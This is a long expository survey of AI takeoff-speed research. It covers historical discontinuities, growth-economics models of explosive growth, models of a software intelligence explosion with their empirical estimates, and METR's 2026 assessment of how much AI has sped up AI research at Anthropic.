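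*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, some of which support Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one flew the distance, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The steady gains in speed did not show in the record until range crossed a threshold, much as Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities not to show in the economic figures.

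Other jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was quicker for messages over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement per dollar.

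One case even resembles a mathematical singularity. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following an accelerating curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing at that pace. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

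AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that a large jump was unlikely by default, and that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception were uncompelling, "but not decisively so". This is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump to AGI. It is much weaker evidence against a quick takeoff, since the AI workers in the table tripled their output every year without a jump.

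### Why research keeps getting harder

Growth economists started by asking why growth has been so steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep various technologies improving. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put Bloom's estimates into a model of the economy, which implied that research effort must rise about ninefold each time productivity doubles just to keep growth constant.

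Rich countries have managed this by employing more and more researchers. Tom Davidson explained the longer history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For most of the past, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further and made growth accelerate. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. If AI can do human work, extra output can again pay for more workers, which restores the earlier feedback loop.

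Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the loop as two equations. Y is output, A is productivity, K is the stock of machines and AI workers, and I is research effort:

Y = AK^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research effort helps at any one time. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Bloom's estimates put λ/φ at about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent.

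Suppose an economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research. If β is 1, the doubled stock produces twice as much, and the productivity gained from the extra research raises this to 2.5 times. The economy can then more than double everything again, so growth speeds up. If β is 0.5, output rises only about 1.8 times and growth slows down. Growth speeds up whenever β is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the true value to be close to 1, since a second factory identical to the first should make as much as the first. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. But the result assumes that AI can do essentially all human work, including the jobs hardest to automate.

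### When some of the work stays human

In their 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production as a set of tasks, many of them essential, that machines take over one by one. If more of one task can't make up for less of another, the tasks that people still do come to limit the whole economy, however good the machines become at the rest.

Thorstad's arithmetic about slow steps in research applies here to total output. If machines do nine-tenths of the work instantly and people move to the remaining tenth, output can rise at most tenfold. This limit says nothing about how quickly output gets there. The table shows the average extra growth if the economy reaches its limit in 5, 10 or 40 years:

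| Work left to people | Highest possible output | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 32% a year | 15% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 10% | 10 times | 58% a year | 26% a year | 6% a year |
| 1% | 100 times | 151% a year | 58% a year | 12% a year |

Erdil and Besiroglu accept in their summary of the paper, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, that growth might never become explosive if a quarter of tasks stay unautomated and the rest can't substitute for them. Growth in the first row also stays below their threshold of 30 per cent a year unless automation takes about five years or less. The last few tasks matter so much because, as the bottom row shows, reducing the human share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit as much as automating the first 90 per cent did.

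The table assumes that people always want the tasks in the same proportions. If customers would accept a cheap automated lesson instead of one with a human teacher, the limit is higher.

### Nordhaus looks for warning signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a singularity in the American economy, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. He argued that a singularity depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computers. If they can do it easily, computers take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper, and since computers help to make more computers, growth accelerates. If they can't, computing becomes almost free but adds little to growth, because the other inputs limit it. In a simulation with fairly easy replacement and capital that improved by 10 per cent a year, growth became extremely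 high after about 70 years.

He then listed six things that should be visible if a singularity were on its way:

| Sign | Result | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, slowly | about 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | no | |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | yes, slowly | more than 100 years |
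| Statistics are missing large productivity gains | no | |

Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and had fallen to about 1 per cent a year by 2000–2014. Capital's share of income had risen by roughly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent, the level Nordhaus associated with a singularity, around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he reached much the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of that version, two of seven tests pointed to a date at least a century away and the other five failed.

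Nordhaus's analysis describes the economy up to 2015 well, but its forecast depends on trends continuing in a straight line, which they would not do in a takeoff. Nordhaus expected the economy to "flash warning signals" in good time, but an economist who applied his tests in year 0 of the tripling example would have found almost nothing, five years before output doubled in twelve months. Researchers have since turned to more direct evidence, especially how much AI speeds up AI research, which could change long before the national accounts do.

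### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson tried to forecast the takeoff from its causes. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The model works in four steps:

1. It combines computing power and the quality of algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute". An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing doubles effective compute.
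2. It estimates how much effective compute developers would need to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, and how much less would be enough for 20 per cent.
3. It projects how fast effective compute will grow as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.
4. It adds feedback. AI that does more tasks attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can soon do more tasks still.

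Suppose the gap between the two systems is 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, developers need four years to close it. If feedback raises growth from tenfold in the first year to twentyfold in the second and fiftyfold in the third, they need three.

Davidson's central estimate was also about three years, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected clearly superhuman AI within another year. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about one in four, and the chance of one longer than ten years at about one in five. A three-year takeoff is "gradual" only in the sense that each step builds on earlier ones. It counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale and is shorter than a single term of many governments.

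The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model, because in 2023 nobody had trained an AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and few could say how much larger such an AI would need to be. At steady tenfold growth a year, a hundredfold gap takes two years to close and a hundred-million-fold gap takes eight. The model also measures what AI could readily do, but companies may take much longer to let AI do it. Since 2025, forecasters have mostly moved on to models of AI research itself, including ones in which software improves while the supply of chips stays fixed.

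### Even odds on explosive growth

In the same year, Erdil and Besiroglu examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They defined it as world output exceeding its previous peak by 30 per cent within a year, about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even.

Two of the favourable arguments are the feedback loop between output and ideas, and the surge in growth from automating many tasks quickly. The third is that an economy could grow rapidly by adding AI workers, even if technology did not improve. By one calculation, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing and 2023 chip prices, an AI equivalent to one worker might need about $15,000 of computing. An economy that invested more than a fifth of its output could then add such workers fast enough to grow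 by 30 per cent a year.

That calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the computing cost three times as much, the economy would have to invest about 43 per cent of its output. The calculation also treats wear on equipment as negligible, although it assumes that chips last about three years. At that rate, replacing old chips would use up a large part of the investment. On the other hand, it holds technology constant, and chips and algorithms have kept improving. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called such studies useful thought experiments with a limited method, which is a fair description of this one.

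Erdil and Besiroglu found most of the objections weak when they put numbers on them. For instance, energy use could grow a thousandfold before it reached a hard limit, and cities could cover about a hundred times as much land. Erdil and Besiroglu took three objections more seriously: automation might take a century, people might not trust AI enough to let it work unsupervised, and governments might restrict it.

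Restrictions would probably have to be global and long-lasting, because any country that refused to join could grow much faster than the rest, and better algorithms would keep making advanced AI cheaper to train. Rival states would find such restrictions very hard to organise, but a singleton could impose them easily. The takeoff might therefore be much slower if the world united before it began.

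## When would AI research speed itself up? Growth models since 2025

Most models built since 2025 are narrower than Davidson's 2023 model. They hold chips and human staff fixed to test whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Researchers usually call this outcome a software intelligence explosion. It matters for the claim about speed because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can run better software on the chips it already has.

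### The condition for acceleration

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of the software, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is 0.5, the rate rises by only about 40 per cent, because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time efficiency doubles, unless more researchers join.

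With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. The result can change if AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Since C is fixed, this is again the growth law dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when r > 1, so when λ > β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and progress accelerates if the extra workers speed up research more than the harder ideas slow it down.

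Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

| λ | β | λ ÷ β | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 22 months | 14 years |

The first row meets the condition for a software intelligence explosion, but its progress is still rather slow. AI researchers might start much faster than human researchers, though. If they completed the first doubling eight times as fast, all ten doublings would take 11 months in the first row and 21 months in the last, where progress slows throughout. So the starting pace can matter more than whether λ exceeds β.

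Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right if AI can already do all of the research. If it can't, growth could be slower than the equation predicts, because making more copies of a system that chooses poor research questions doesn't improve its choices.

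### Estimates from the history of software

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the gain from a growing workforce just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every nine, the ratio is 12/9, or about 1.3. Many papers call this ratio r as well. It isn't the exponent in the growth law, but the two pass 1 at the same point.

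Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published estimates in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, and put the ratio between 1 and 4. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, compares their range with other published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They include one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden from 2025, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho from 2024, and two by Ho and Parker Whitfill from 2025:

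| Estimate | Kind of software | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend well below it.

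Davidson and Houlden also estimated the size and speed of an explosion, using guesses about the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, and the distance between present software and the best possible. They put the chance that AI would make more than three years' progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in the same time at only about 20 per cent. A year's progress here means the recent annual gain from better software and more computing power combined. Three years' progress in one would be a very large change, but it might not take AI all the way from human level to superintelligence.

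These estimates share a weakness because companies were buying far more computing power while they hired more researchers. If cheap computing made many of the discoveries possible, a calculation that counts only researchers overstates their contribution and therefore the returns. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the highest central figure in the table, call their evidence highly uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they conclude that targeted experiments would be the best way to make progress. One reader answered that it would be better to study the real tasks AI has to take over, and whether AI is getting better at learning from little data or on the job.

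Better data still wouldn't settle whether progress will accelerate, because any measurement covers only a limited stretch of progress. Returns of 1.5 over the past decade are evidence for acceleration, but Ord shows that they can't confirm it, since returns may change later.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out which of their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so a laboratory with a hundred times as many AI researchers would have no more chips to test their ideas on.

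How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows what happens to research output when labour grows and experimental computing stays the same, if the two start with equal weight:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
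| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times | 330 times |

Below an elasticity of 1, output hits a ceiling, and software progress must eventually slow unless researchers find ways to make experiments cheaper. At exactly 1, with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour has only the effect of a tenfold increase, so λ must be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. Above 1, extra thinking can increasingly make up for missing experiments, and the original condition eventually applies again.

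In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies had bought far more of it per researcher, as firms do when one input can replace another. The first specification gave an elasticity of about 2.6.

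But the largest models had grown as well. If a company has ten times as much computing power and its best model takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the best models it could run. This gave an elasticity of about zero. The two specifications' results fall in the top and bottom rows of the table, so an explosion is possible under one but not the other.

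The choice between the two specifications depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. If they do, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing, and the first specification is closer to the truth. If an idea has to be tried at full size, the second is closer. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams more people and others more chips. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

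There is some evidence that gains from better algorithms depend on model size. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on model size raised efficiency 2,700-fold, while all the others together raised it only about 2.6-fold. If future algorithms also need ever larger training runs to be worth using, better software will bring only limited progress on a fixed number of chips.

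Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies have been building larger models every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large sizes and little reason to look for others. With a fixed supply of chips, they argue, human or AI researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but the historical record can't show how many such methods exist.

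### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find a threshold that companies could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them had both been roughly tripling every year. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The remaining number is how much one more point raises research productivity. Its threshold is roughly 15 per cent per point, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

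Suppose efficiency triples and AI gains seven points. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, the seven points multiply it by about 2.7, which is nearly enough to triple efficiency again (at the unrounded threshold, the multiple is exactly three). If each point raises it by only 9 per cent, they multiply it by about 1.8, so the next improvement is smaller and the process dies down.

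They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still uncertain whether AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become at least nine times as productive.

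The true figure is probably lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. Research also depends on computing power, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. The calculation mixes models too, since the survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the figure seems to be rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by a fifth and the next eight had multiplied it by a further 3.3, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent figure would be 16 per cent, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they don't rule out that it could soon.

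The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate for current AI. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Different estimates of either rate could therefore change their verdict on the same AI systems.

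Even if AI passed the threshold, it might produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Efficiency almost doubles, and then progress stops until someone improves the other stage. AI is likely to be best at problems where it can check the answer quickly, such as making a piece of code run faster. In an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

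AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Software and mathematics might then advance very quickly while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. In that case, an acceleration in AI research would be too narrow to count as a takeoff.

None of this shows when AI research would speed itself up. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute, the quantity in Davidson's model, would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Even then, progress might not accelerate if each successor were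 only slightly better and took just as long to build.

### More tasks and more workers

The equation with λ and β implies that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. In Tadepalli's example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

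Tasks that AI can't do limit the growth of AI research output, as they do in the wider economy. If AI workers were unlimited but could do only half the tasks, research output could rise at most about sixfold, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well more of one task makes up for less of another.

Greater capability has the opposite problem, because it lets AI do more kinds of task without adding workers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI equal to another 1,000. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent, which raises the limit set by human work to about 370 times the original output. But the laboratory still has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers, so its output can at most double. Automating 99 per cent of the tasks would raise the human limit above 100,000 times the original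 output, but actual output could still at most double. If the software became ten times as efficient instead, the same chips could run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and output could rise almost 11-fold.

Sustained acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return. The efficiency return is how many times the AI workforce doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the limit set by human work. For progress to accelerate in the long run, the smaller return has to be above 1.

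He estimates the efficiency return from the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates based on training costs lowers the figure to about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, just above the threshold.

The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, it has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. A hundred hours of human work would shrink to 40, then 16, then about 6. He attributes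 a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. Together, these estimates give a capability return of 3.45.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input:

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Above 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% of draws |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% of draws |
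| Both | | | 49% of draws |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise forecast. The more reliable result is that efficiency holds progress back. It has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws, and in 37 per cent it prevents an explosion that capability would have allowed. The reverse happens in only 7 per cent.

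The efficiency condition is the harder one to meet because, relative to what each condition requires, AI has recently been learning to do longer tasks much faster than it has been getting cheaper to run. At the central estimates, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in the model, while the capability return could fall by more than two-thirds before it mattered.

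The efficiency estimate is also very uncertain. The return would have been about 1.4 if Tadepalli had used only the test of science questions, and about 0.1 if he had used only the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on model size. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happens in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate is also questionable because it assumes that the lengths of 96 test tasks follow the same pattern as real research, including projects much longer than any in the test. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would show only that AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If those abilities matter for research, the work left to people will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli calculates.

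His model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns were high. On the other hand, the model could underestimate how much AI would speed up research, because it would count AI becoming much better than people at choosing projects only as an improvement in efficiency. And because it always leaves some tasks to people, it can't describe what would happen once AI did all the research, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

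### Why infinity needs ever shorter loops

In Tadepalli's equations, any software intelligence explosion reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's work shows how much this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Feedback between a microphone and its speaker also grows in steps, because each increase in volume has to travel through the air to the microphone, which takes about a tenth of a second at 30 metres.

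Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement it brings. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … eventually exceeds every finite number

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is finite. If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish within that time, and their combined improvements exceed every finite level.

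The table compares three cases in which the first round takes 12 months. In the first case, each round takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on). In the second, the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on). In the third, the times halve until they reach a minimum of one month.

| Rounds completed | Halving every time | 12/n months | Halving, but never below one month |
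|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 23.3 months | 27 months | 23.5 months |
| 10 | 23.98 months | 35 months | 28.5 months |
| 100 | just under 24 months | 62 months | 118.5 months |
| 1,000 | just under 24 months | 90 months | 1,018.5 months |

If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total stays below 24 months, however many rounds there are. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year.

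The size of each improvement matters little for whether there is a singularity. If the first round took 12 months and each later round took half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite at 24 months even if every round added only 1 to it. Capability would never become infinite if every round took at least a month, even if each one multiplied it by a million.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that might speed up AI research have very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. A model that takes several weeks to train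 can't start helping with its successor until that training is done.

This removes a step that many earlier models took for granted. In the growth law dA/dt = kA^r, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in a finite time, but under other laws it can continue without doing so. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times its original level after a year and would still be finite at every later date.

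### How fast growth could be without a singularity

Ord thinks a software intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, now at the pace of machines. Finally, progress levels off as the software approaches a limit, which might be set by the chips, the training data or the basic design of the AI system. That limit could lie well below the highest possible intelligence.

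The pace of growth in the machine-paced phase depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose the minimum generation time is one month. If each generation is 10 per cent better, capability roughly triples every year, about as fast as algorithms were already improving. If each generation is twice as good, capability grows about 4,000-fold a year. The minimum generation time rules out a singularity in both cases, but it doesn't show which to expect.

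Progress could also be very fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast as people could alone, and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In that version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

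MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while drug trials and large physics experiments would still take time. Because human thinking would hardly speed up, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

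## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Until 2026, outsiders had to judge AI's effect on AI research mostly from released models and from what staff at AI companies said about their own work. Then Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration probably came from AI.

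### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free during the work.

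The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this matters because a new model can be helping to build its successor while the public still has the previous one, so the useful date is the day most employees could start using the new one. METR worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models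 to benchmarks less than its rivals do. At 1.4 to 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about 17 to 23 months of progress.

The choice of Anthropic models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He concedes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a lasting change of pace.

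METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One possible factor is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked the change to these models. Human research also explains at least some of the jump at Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The 80 per cent therefore applies to the pace in autumn 2026, not to the whole rise since October 2025.

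Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result, which counts in METR's favour. Mowshowitz says that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

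Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

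METR would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3. All these figures are for tasks with clear goals, on tests that are becoming too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

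If progress as a whole has doubled, the people doing the research must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tries to calculate how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The calculation has three steps.

Cotra first separates effective compute into algorithms and chips. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so all the extra progress must come from algorithms. Suppose effective compute used to double twice a year, once from more training compute and once from better algorithms. To get four doublings a year while training compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because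 the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She next assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research speed grows only with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The answer depends heavily on that assumption. With an elasticity of 2.6, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the same gains would need only about 3.2 to 5.7 times as much labour. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could quite double the rate. So if AI labour has doubled the rate without an unusual increase in computing for experiments, the shortage of chips can't be as severe as the most pessimistic estimates imply.

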